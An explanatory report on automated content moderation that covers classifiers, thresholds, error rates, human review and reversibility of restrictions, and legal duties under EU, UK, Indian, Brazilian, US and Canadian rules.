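# Human review and reversibility in automated decisions about online speech and access to information

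## How automated systems decide what people may post and see

Content moderation is deciding which posts, accounts and pages an online service carries and how widely it shows them. Social networks, search engines, app stores and internet providers all moderate content, partly under their own rules and partly under national law. Software now makes most of these decisions. An automated decision is a restriction on speech or access that software imposes without a person judging that case first. For example, software may remove a video seconds after its owner uploads it, or a school filter may block a health website, before anyone has reviewed either.

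The first automated moderation tools were spam filters and lists of banned words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, dates the wider use of artificial intelligence to 2017, when Facebook described using it to find and remove violent extremist posts. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators at work just as social media use rose, and platforms filled the gap with software, which they kept using afterwards. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million notices that eight very large platforms had filed with an EU database, and found that software had enforced the vast majority of the decisions reported in them.

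### The kinds of restriction

Removal takes a post away from its author and its potential readers. Demotion, or reduced reach, leaves the post up but ranks it lower in feeds and recommendations. The author may never learn of the demotion, and readers cannot notice posts they did not see. Platforms also blur pictures, attach labels and limit forwarding, according to Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023). The UK communications regulator based the report on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

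Disabling an account affects its owner more than removing a single post, because the owner can lose old photographs, contacts and sometimes a livelihood as well as the ability to post. A website block stops an address from loading on a particular network or in a whole country, which affects both the site's owner and anyone who wants to visit. Search removal leaves a page online but drops it from the results, where most people would have found it. An age gate turns away anyone the system classifies as a minor, including adults it misclassifies and adults who will not provide an identity document.

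Some restrictions apply in only one country. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts over 27 million items that the company restricted under local law in the second half of 2025, and attributes the high volumes in a few countries such as Indonesia partly to automatic blocks. Someone who lives outside the country where their post is restricted may see no sign of the restriction.

### One post from upload to outcome

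The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes one of the Board's earliest cases. The Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions. A user had posted a pink image to Instagram, with text in Portuguese, to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of the image's eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, which Meta's rules generally forbid but allow for medical and educational purposes.

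When a platform receives a picture, its software typically checks first whether it is a copy of something the platform has already judged. The software converts the file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with those stored in a hash bank. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes two sorts of hash. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only perfect copies. A perceptual hash is similar for similar pictures, so it also catches resized copies, but it is easier to fool because an attacker can craft a harmless-looking file whose hash matches that of a banned one.

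A match normally stops publication. This works well for known images of child sexual abuse, because no context would make them acceptable, but badly where context matters. For example, a human-rights group documenting a war crime and an armed group celebrating it may post the same footage, which has the same hash in both cases.

*Algorithmic content moderation*, a primer by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, sets out two techniques, matching and prediction. A new picture has no earlier copy to match, so a predictive model has to assess it. This model is usually a classifier. Reviewers label a large set of past posts as, say, "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to approximate their judgments. It then scores each new post on how likely it is to break a given rule. Some newer systems use a large language model for this job, including the enforcement tools covered in Bloomberg's *Meta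 to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* notes that moderation teams can update language models quickly when a policy changes, and that teams also use these models to manage appeals and draft notices to users.

The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the software acts or sends the case to a person. Many systems in effect have two thresholds. The software immediately removes posts that score above the higher one. Posts that score between the two wait for a moderator, often still visible but sometimes shown to fewer people. The software takes no action on posts below the lower one unless a user reports them. Ofcom points out that it makes little difference whether this happens just before or just after publication, provided it takes seconds.

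In the breast cancer case, a nudity classifier removed the image even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top. Meta later improved how its systems read text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission describes this as a clear and specific explanation that refers to the relevant law or term of service. The user can then usually appeal, and the platform either upholds the restriction or restores the post. An appeal does not guarantee human review. In a case about footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that Meta's software had removed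 the post and then rejected the user's appeal, basing both decisions on a classifier score.

Ofcom's account dates from 2023, when classifiers generally complemented human moderators. The steps it describes still apply, but the division of labour has changed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person to do so, and that people now mostly sample and measure the results.

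### Wrongful removals and misses

Automated systems can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is a restriction on something that the applicable rule or law allows. A miss, or false negative, is something that breaks the rule or law but stays in place. Two ratios describe how often these errors occur, namely precision, the share of restrictions that were correct, and recall, the share of violating items that the system caught.

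Suppose users upload 1,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule. The invented figures below show how one classifier might handle these posts at three thresholds.

| Removal threshold | Violating posts removed | Wrongful removals | Misses | Permitted posts left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49 | 1 | 51 | 899 | 98% | 49% |
| 0.80 | 72 | 8 | 28 | 892 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 840 | 60% | 90% |

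Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 18 more violations and removes 52 more permitted posts, nearly three for each extra violation. A better classifier would improve every row, but someone would still have to choose a threshold. In 2023, early in the Israel-Gaza conflict, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence, for content from the region. The Oversight Board concluded that this made Meta less likely to miss violations but led to drastic removal of posts that broke no rule.

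Published error rates depend heavily on what the mistakes are divided by. In the middle row, wrongful removals are 10% of removals but only 0.8% of all posts. Meta divides by all posts. It says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. That could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and it doesn't measure precision, the share of removals that were correct. TikTok's EU figures for late 2025 come closer to measuring precision. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions.

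"Correct" in such figures means correct under the platform's own rules, as Agarwal and colleagues state in their definitions, so a platform can enforce a bad rule with perfect precision.

### Why platforms automate and why people object

The most obvious reason to automate moderation is volume. At ten seconds a post, reviewing 100 billion posts would keep more than half a million people busy full-time for three months. Automation is also faster. Removing a post within seconds prevents nearly all viewing, while a post waiting for human review may stay up for hours. Review work also harms the people who do it. EFF, a frequent critic of automated moderation, considers sparing reviewers from horrific material its main benefit, but notes that the people who label training data see much the same material.

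Software can also be better than human reviewers at a given task. Meta (2026) announced that it would shift enforcement to newer AI systems over the next few years. It said that in early tests these systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

The objections concern context, language and accountability. The breast cancer image is a typical example of a failure to account for context. According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that software built to detect terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, since people would have noticed the loss of three-quarters of all ordinary Arabic posts. The figure predates current language models, but part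 of the cause persists. EFF cites 2025 research that found inconsistent and inaccurate training labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages.

Accountability becomes harder when many services rely on the same technology. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's review of more than 200 papers, found that most platforms use ready-made language models, so a handful of models shape public discussion with almost no democratic control. The center considers the models most promising for sorting complex cases, explaining decisions and speeding up appeals.

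### Where a person can enter

In prior review, a person judges a case before the restriction takes effect. Ofcom calls it uncommon for services to review everything this way, and names Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life as two that do. More often, prior review covers only the posts whose scores fall between the two thresholds.

Staff can also track the number of removals and complaints as the system runs, and raise a threshold or switch off a classifier. This is the natural way to deal with faults that affect many posts at once, such as the bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025.

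Review after a restriction takes effect happens either on appeal or by sampling. Appeals cover only decisions that someone contested, which leaves out most readers and anyone who never learned of a demotion. Sampling fills part of that gap. Reviewers judge a random selection of past decisions afresh, including decisions to leave posts up, and find errors that nobody complained about, though usually too late to help the people affected. These reviewers also tend to share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they check, so they can miss an error in the rulebook, as Agarwal and colleagues warn.

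Policy documents use a different vocabulary. An expert group set up by the European Commission named three approaches in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces its definitions:

- **In the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The group adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- **On the loop:** a person can intervene while others design the system, and monitors it in operation.
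- **In command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

A person who reviews every post before it appears is "in the loop." An engineer who watches removal rates is "on the loop," and an executive who rules that no classifier may disable an account is "in command." Appeals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" may mean only that users can complain afterwards, so it helps to ask when a person gets involved and in what share of cases.

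Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, considers live oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because someone can still step in before harm occurs. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also cautions that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes, and gives the example of outsourced moderators who must assess disturbing material within seconds.

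### What "reversible" can mean

Reversibility is how fully and quickly a platform can undo a wrong decision and its effects. In the narrowest sense, it means that the platform can restore the item. This is often easy if the platform has kept a copy, but the restored item may carry new restrictions. After the Oversight Board took up a case about a video of hostages whom Hamas had seized on October 7, 2023, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen, limited it to adults, and excluded it from recommendations.

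Undoing the effects of a removal is harder than restoring the post. If a platform restores the announcement of a Saturday march on Monday, the march is already over. A removal may also count against the account, and the Oversight Board notes that because software works so quickly, violations can accumulate until the platform disables the account. Restoring one post does not help much if the penalty stays on the record. Some losses are never discovered, and EFF cites a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes has vanished in this way.

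The decision may also have been copied elsewhere, and those copies need correcting. In Colombia, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of Meta's hash banks, and the software began removing the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, so even after a user won an appeal, the software kept removing the cartoon from other people's pages. When several companies share a bank, the correction has to reach all of them.

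## When the law requires a human reviewer

Few laws require a person to approve a restriction on speech before it takes effect. Most human review duties apply later, when a user complains, or apply to the running of the system as a whole. EU law has the most detailed set, spread across three regulations and a directive that differ in their wording and in the services they cover. A platform that removes one video for copyright infringement and another as terrorist propaganda may therefore have to give the two uploaders different kinds of human review.

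### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR has no rule specifically about content moderation, but it applies to personal data, which it defines broadly enough to include a post that a platform can link to its author.

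The leading interpretation comes from SCHUFA (C-634/21), a case about credit scores decided by the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

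The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so in practice the score determined the outcome. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could withhold its reasoning because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

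Removing a post or disabling an account is plainly a decision, so SCHUFA matters more when a person nominally takes part. Suppose an outside vendor's classifier scores posts for a social network, and the network's moderators confirm 99 of every 100 removals it recommends. Under the Court's reasoning, the vendor's score may itself be the decision, and the moderators' approval would not take it outside Article 22. The argument is weaker when moderators use their own platform's classifier, because one company then has both the score and the information needed to explain it.

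The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A company can take a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article does not list the safeguards that an authorising law must contain, but the Court held that they include the same three rights, along with measures to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

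Article 22(4) also bars automated decisions based on data that reveal such things as political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Posts often reveal these things, although a platform could argue that its classifier assesses the words and not the belief behind them. The GDPR's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, add that such decisions should not concern children, which creates a difficulty for services that automatically restrict teenagers' accounts.

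It is unclear which exception covers moderation. A platform can argue that enforcing its terms is necessary for its contract with users, though a critic may reply that it could have employed people to do so. The DSA may also count as a law that authorises automated moderation, since it expressly provides for the practice and sets safeguards. But the DSA applies without prejudice to the GDPR, never obliges a platform to automate, and exempts many smaller services from its complaint rules. For a small forum, the contract exception looks like the safer basis, and it gives users a right to human intervention.

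The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed the overlap in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which was open for comment until 31 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR quo vadis*, the board considers that removals and account suspensions may qualify as decisions under Article 22(1) of the GDPR. If they do and no human is involved, the platform needs an exception and the accompanying safeguards. A summary by the law firm Morais Leitão, *EDPB issues Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adds that the board wants human oversight in the handling of notices about illegal content, which the DSA itself does not require at that stage.

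### Mekić v X and the test of significant effect

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted a message on X about EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. It included the Dutch word for child pornography and a link to a news article. X's detection software flagged the post and hid Mekić's account from search. X did not tell him, and he learned of it only because other users could not find him. Five days later, after a further review, X concluded that the restriction was wrong and lifted it, again without telling him.

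Mekić asked X for his data and for an explanation of any automated decisions, and went to court when the company referred him in general terms to its privacy policy. X argued that the decision to restrict his account was not automated because people had set the parameters of the detection system. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this on 4 July 2024. It asked whether a person had taken part in that particular decision. In the court's view, human intervention requires someone with the power to change the restriction to assess it, taking all the relevant data into account. X's argument would have left Article 22 covering almost nothing, since people set the parameters of every moderation system.

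The court also found that the restriction had a significant effect on Mekić. He used the account professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court added that X might have reported him to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material, and that the United States might then have refused him entry. This part of the reasoning is less secure, because X denied making any report and the same court found too little evidence of one to order disclosure. The court counted possible effects, following European guidance on decisions with the potential to affect someone significantly.

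The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, so the ruling does not establish a right to prior review. It faulted the company for not informing Mekić when it imposed the restriction, since notice would have given him a chance to object, and for answering his later request late and incompletely. It gave X one month to supply the information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

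A day later, the same court decided a separate claim under the DSA. It held that X's first replies had been too vague to count as a statement of reasons and awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). This was apparently the first award of damages under the DSA (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

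X appealed against the order to disclose its internal records from Guano, a system that lists every action on an account in order and so should help show whether a person ever looked at the case. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's trade secrecy claims. It let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because precise timings might help people who run bots. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling of 14 April 2026 applied the existing right of access to one set of facts and did not reinterpret it.

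The Ghent Court of Appeal took a narrower view of what counts as significant in a June 2024 judgment, described in Stolle (2024), *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*. During 2021, Meta had deleted several of a politician's posts, attached warnings to his page and reduced the page's reach. The court held that only the reduced reach had a legal or similarly significant effect, because a politician depends on spreading messages. It accepted that the contract exception could in principle cover enforcement of Meta's rules, but found that Meta lacked adequate safeguards for the reduced reach, since no person had taken part in the decision and the politician could not contest it. Meta failed to show any human intervention for all but one of the sanctions, so a platform that does use reviewers needs records to prove their involvement.

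Under the Ghent approach, Article 22 covers many account-level restrictions, but most removals of single posts fall outside it. A broader argument is that every removal has a legal effect because the platform is enforcing a contract with the user. This is hard to reconcile with the Ghent judgment, and designers cannot yet rely on either position across the EU.

Access decisions raise the same difficulty. An age check that wrongly turns away an adult uses personal data, but the significance of the refusal probably depends on what the site offers. An adult loses more by being shut out of a support forum than a games site. A website block that applies to everyone on a network usually involves no evaluation of individual readers, so Article 22 gives them little help against it.

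### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks the proposal's progress. The Commission wanted to rewrite the opening of Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may take automated decisions, and to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. This would have answered the objection that a platform could always hire more moderators. People would have kept the right to obtain human intervention afterwards.

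Member states have been less willing to change the article. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this. The Council's presidency circulated a further revision, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), on 21 May. In June, Barczentewicz, who favours reform, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was trimming the statute and leaving more of its interpretation to regulators, whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The existing wording of Article 22 remains law until both the Council and the European Parliament adopt a change.

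### First decisions and complaints under the DSA

The DSA does not require a person to make the first decision. When someone reports illegal content, a hosting service may use software to process the notice and decide on it, if it tells the sender (Article 16(6)). When the service restricts a post, the statement of reasons must tell the affected user about any use of automation, including whether software detected the post (Article 17(3)(c)). Even with this disclosure, the decision must be diligent, objective and proportionate.

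Article 20 requires human involvement when a user complains. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge about a removal, reduced visibility, a suspension or a loss of earnings from their content. Someone whose report the platform rejected can complain too. The article's sixth paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely on automation alone.

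*Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) sets out large gaps in the complaint duty. The duty applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store content and distribute it to the public, and only if the company running them is at least medium-sized, with 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Internet access providers and content delivery networks do not have to give users a statement of reasons or an appeal, even if they choose to moderate. The DSA therefore does not require an access provider that blocks a website to offer human review, though EU net neutrality law forbids it to block without a legal basis. Husovec considers the position of search engines unsettled, because some of their features may count as platforms.

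Some decisions on large platforms also fall outside the duty. Users cannot invoke Article 20 against a warning label. They generally cannot use it against decisions by volunteer moderators, such as Wikipedia's editors, unless the company instructed the moderators. If a platform removes something because a national authority sent it a formal order under the DSA, the user must normally challenge the order itself. Husovec suggests an exception when a platform removes more than the order required, since the authority cannot reverse a decision it did not make.

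### A person in each complaint, or staff who supervise the system

Lawyers read Article 20(6) in two ways. Many assume that a person must help decide every complaint. The MEP Pascal Arimont did so in January 2026 when he asked the Commission, in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, how it enforces the "prohibition" on deciding complaints solely by automated means. Husovec writes that humans must oversee the reasoned decisions on complaints, and he expects complainants to receive at least a proper response to their objections.

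Others think qualified staff need only supervise the system that decides complaints. In 2024, Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argued for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff rather than large numbers of reviewers. These staff would improve both the software and its communication with users. Under this approach, staff might set the rules for complaint decisions, examine samples and take over unusual cases, while most complainants would never reach a person.

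The wording partly supports both the view that a person must contribute to each decision and the view that supervising the software is enough. The decisions are reasoned answers to individual complaints, which suggests that each answer needs a human contribution. The requirement that decisions not be solely automated would also add little if supervising the software were enough. On the other hand, "supervision" is an odd word for deciding cases. Three years before the DSA, the same legislators had made copyright removals "subject to human review", and they chose a looser phrase this time. Recital 58 of the DSA has the same ambiguity. It calls for complaint systems to be subject to human review where platforms use automated means, which could mean reviewing a system without reviewing each of its decisions.

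A platform that rejected an Article 20 complaint on a classifier score alone, as Meta rejected the appeal in the Al-Shifa Hospital case, would breach the article if each complaint needs a human reviewer. If human supervision of the system is enough, compliance would depend on what staff had done beforehand, for example whether they had tested that score on appeals and checked a sample of rejections.

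The SCHUFA judgment supports individual review, at least for serious restrictions. If the DSA is the law that authorises a platform to suspend accounts automatically, it must give account holders a right to human intervention from the company, and only Article 20(6) could provide that right. This argument does not extend to restrictions without a significant effect. The law could consistently require a person to review each disputed account suspension and allow supervised software to review disputes over, say, a minor loss of visibility, though Article 20(6) does not expressly draw that line. Husovec has some sympathy for varying the requirement by severity, but as a proposal for what the law should be.

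On balance, the text better supports the view that a person must be involved in deciding each complaint, and a platform that follows this view will comply under either reading. Deciding complaints without a person carries the most legal risk when software rejects a complaint. When software grants one and restores the post, the complainant has no reason to object, but the person who reported the post may.

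### Copyright and terrorist content

EU copyright law is clearer about the reviewer's task. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large content-sharing services liable for infringing uploads unless they have a licence or have made best efforts to obtain one and to keep identified works off the service. In practice, services need upload filters to do this, so Article 17(9) requires a complaint procedure and makes decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review". In context, this means review after a complaint, and the directive does not require a person to approve each automatic block.

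Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that lead to filtering, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. In its 2022 judgment in case C-401/19, the Court agreed that filtering restricts that freedom but upheld the article because of its safeguards. One of these was human review of complaints, which the Court treated as an addition to the limits on the filters themselves. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression, no matter how good the complaint procedure is. The law also cannot require services to block material if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that it infringes. A parody that copies a film scene may match the original exactly, so a match alone does not prove that the upload is unlawful.

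The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 requires human involvement earlier, while the software is running. A service that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must take specific measures against it, which may but need not include automated tools. If the service uses technical measures, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and prevent the removal of material that is not terrorist content. The word "verification" suggests that people check actual results as well as monitor the system. The regulation does not specify how many results they must check, or whether they must do so before removal.

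The same regulation can, however, make human review harder for the service. When an authority sends a removal order, the service normally has one hour to comply. A public official has already judged the content, but the service's own staff have little time to question the order. Critics argue that the deadline and the broad definition of terrorist content encourage platforms to automate. For news outlets, the European Media Freedom Act normally requires very large platforms to hear an outlet before suspending it or restricting its content, but it does not expressly require a person to consider the reply.

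### Why the AI Act seldom applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard an output or stop the system. The Act does not list content moderation as high-risk, so this requirement does not cover it. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to add the recommendation systems of very large social networks to the high-risk list, but the final text left them out. These systems are not moderation tools, but they often carry out demotions.

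Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models built into very large platforms and search engines fall under the DSA's risk-management rules, unless a model creates significant systemic risks that those rules do not cover. If a company used one language model both to moderate posts and to rank job applicants, Article 14 of the AI Act would require human oversight of the ranking but not of the moderation. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses, so this could change without new legislation.

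### The United Kingdom, India, Brazil and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the general restriction only for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. For other significant decisions, a company can rely on most lawful grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. The company must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's purely formal approval does not count. For platforms, the main difference from EU law is that they no longer have to fit ordinary automated suspensions into the exceptions for contract, legal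 authorisation or consent. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires complaint procedures for users whose posts a service takes down, but does not expressly require a person to decide those complaints.

Under Rule 4(4) of India's Information Technology Rules 2021, large social media services must try to use technology to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already removed under a legal order. They must have appropriate human oversight of these tools and periodically review their accuracy, fairness, bias and effects on privacy. When a service removes a post on its own initiative, Rule 4(8) gives the user a chance to dispute the removal, and the service's resident grievance officer must oversee the process. This resembles the supervisory interpretation of the DSA, because the officer is responsible for the process but has no stated duty to read each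 dispute.

Brazil dropped a requirement for human review from its data protection law. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and that a company made solely by automated processing. The original 2018 text required a natural person to carry out the review, but a presidential measure removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it on the ground that it would burden start-ups and credit scoring. A Brazilian platform can therefore argue that review by a second piece of software satisfies the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts and told them to adopt rules on notices and due process, but it did not require human decisions.

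US law does not generally require a person to review these decisions, and the First Amendment makes such a requirement difficult to impose. Texas came closest to a general right of appeal with a 2021 law, HB 20. It requires the largest platforms to explain removals and to decide most appeals within 14 working days, without specifying that a person must decide them. It also forbids them to remove posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Texas argued that it was regulating how platforms treat their customers. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that choosing what to publish is itself protected speech, and that having to explain so many individual decisions would burden that speech.

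One federal appeals court sided with Texas, while another blocked most of a similar Florida law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither court had properly examined the full range of services and functions the laws covered. The majority still considered curating a feed such as Facebook's to be expressive activity, which Texas could not override just to correct the balance of viewpoints. It told the lower courts to examine whether the laws' duties to explain unduly burden expression. A law requiring human review of appeals would probably face the same test, and a platform could point to the cost of reviewers as well as explanations.

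In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice for the First Amendment to protect when a company leaves it to an AI model to determine what is hateful and remove it. If courts took up this point, American platforms would have a constitutional reason to keep people involved in moderation, even though no statute requires it.

### Who must involve a person, and when

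| Decision | Stage | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decision about a person, based solely on automated processing (EU) | First decision, then on request | No solely automated decision without an exception; a right to human intervention where one applies | GDPR, Article 22; SCHUFA |
| Decision on a report of illegal content, or restriction of a user's post or account (EU) | First decision | No person required; the service must disclose automation | DSA, Articles 16(6) and 17(3)(c) |
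| Complaint to a medium-sized or larger online platform (EU) | Later review | Supervision by qualified staff, and no solely automated decision; extent disputed | DSA, Article 20(6) |
| Blocking or removal of an upload for copyright reasons (EU) | Later review, on complaint | Human review | Copyright Directive, Article 17(9); C-401/19 |
| Removal by a service's own technical measures against terrorist content (EU) | While the system runs | Human oversight and verification | Terrorist Content Regulation, Article 5(3) |
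| Ordinary content moderation by AI (EU) | Any | Normally none under this law | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Significant decision about a person, based solely on automated processing (UK) | Later review, on request | Human intervention; stricter limits for sensitive data | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| Automated search for abuse material and known copies by large services (India) | While the system runs | Human oversight and periodic review of the tools | IT Rules 2021, Rule 4(4) |
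| Dispute over a large service's own removal (India) | Later review | Oversight by the resident grievance officer | IT Rules 2021, Rule 4(8) |
| Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests (Brazil) | Later review, on request | Review, but not necessarily by a person | Data protection law, Article 20 |
| Removal by a very large platform (Texas) | Later review | Explanation and appeal, with no stated need for a person; constitutionality disputed | HB 20 |
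| Content moderation in general (US) | Any | No general duty | None |

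## Choosing which other decisions a person checks first

Because the law seldom requires prior review, a service's operators usually have to choose which restrictions a moderator checks before they take effect. A large platform cannot check them all, but if it checks none, it discovers its mistakes only afterwards or never. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, how far staff can trust the software's score, and what a review costs.

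### The criteria

| Criterion | Prior review is worth more when | Prior review is worth less when |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A mistake could cost someone their income or suppress a news report | A mistake costs little, as with a duplicate advert |
| Dependence on context | The same picture may be allowed or forbidden, depending on who posts it and why | No context could make the item acceptable |
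| The system's confidence | The score falls in the middle of the range | The score is very high or very low, and past checks support it |
| Reach | Many people would see the post, or miss it if it disappeared | Few people would notice either way |
| Loss from delay | The decision can wait an hour without much harm | The harm happens within minutes |
| Difficulty of undoing | Restoring the item would not give back what the user lost | The platform can restore everything quickly |

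Mistakes about posts with a large reach do more harm, whether the platform wrongly leaves a post up or wrongly removes it. If a politician with five million followers incites violence, leaving the post up is more dangerous than it would be for an ordinary user, but more people also lose access if software wrongly removes a legitimate speech. A platform that ranked its review queue by reach alone would give the least protection to people with small audiences, who may depend on their accounts just as much.

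### Lost context in the breast cancer case

A post can need human review even when the classifier gives it a high confidence score, as the breast cancer image from Brazil shows. The classifier may have detected the nudity correctly, but whether the post broke the rule depended on its purpose, which the software failed to recognise.

The user posted the image in October 2020 for Pink October, an international awareness campaign. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the user appealed to Meta without success, and the company discovered its error only after the Board took up the case. Meta restored the post in early December and argued there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and called the post's absence during the whole campaign "irreversible harm."

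Meta also argued that the Board should judge the outcome, regardless of whether software or a person had produced it. The Board replied that software that handles context poorly removes too much permitted speech. In this case, excess removal mainly affected women, because Meta's rules treat male and female nipples differently.

For automated removals in general, the Board wanted internal audits and an appeal to a person, but it did not ask for human review before every removal. It accepted that software may have to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent immediately, because waiting could cause irreparable harm. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a later case about a similar mistake, records that Meta assessed whether it could offer appeals to a person for nudity removals and declined.

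Meta did change which posts went to human reviewers. Its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* records a commitment to use manual review where the company had less confidence in its automation, and dates the improved text detection on Instagram to July 2021. The software sent these posts for prior review because it had become better at detecting a possible exception. Meta does not disclose how many of them the reviewers allowed.

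### Canada's impact levels

The Canadian government already sorts automated decisions partly by how hard they are to undo. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels:

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
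| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

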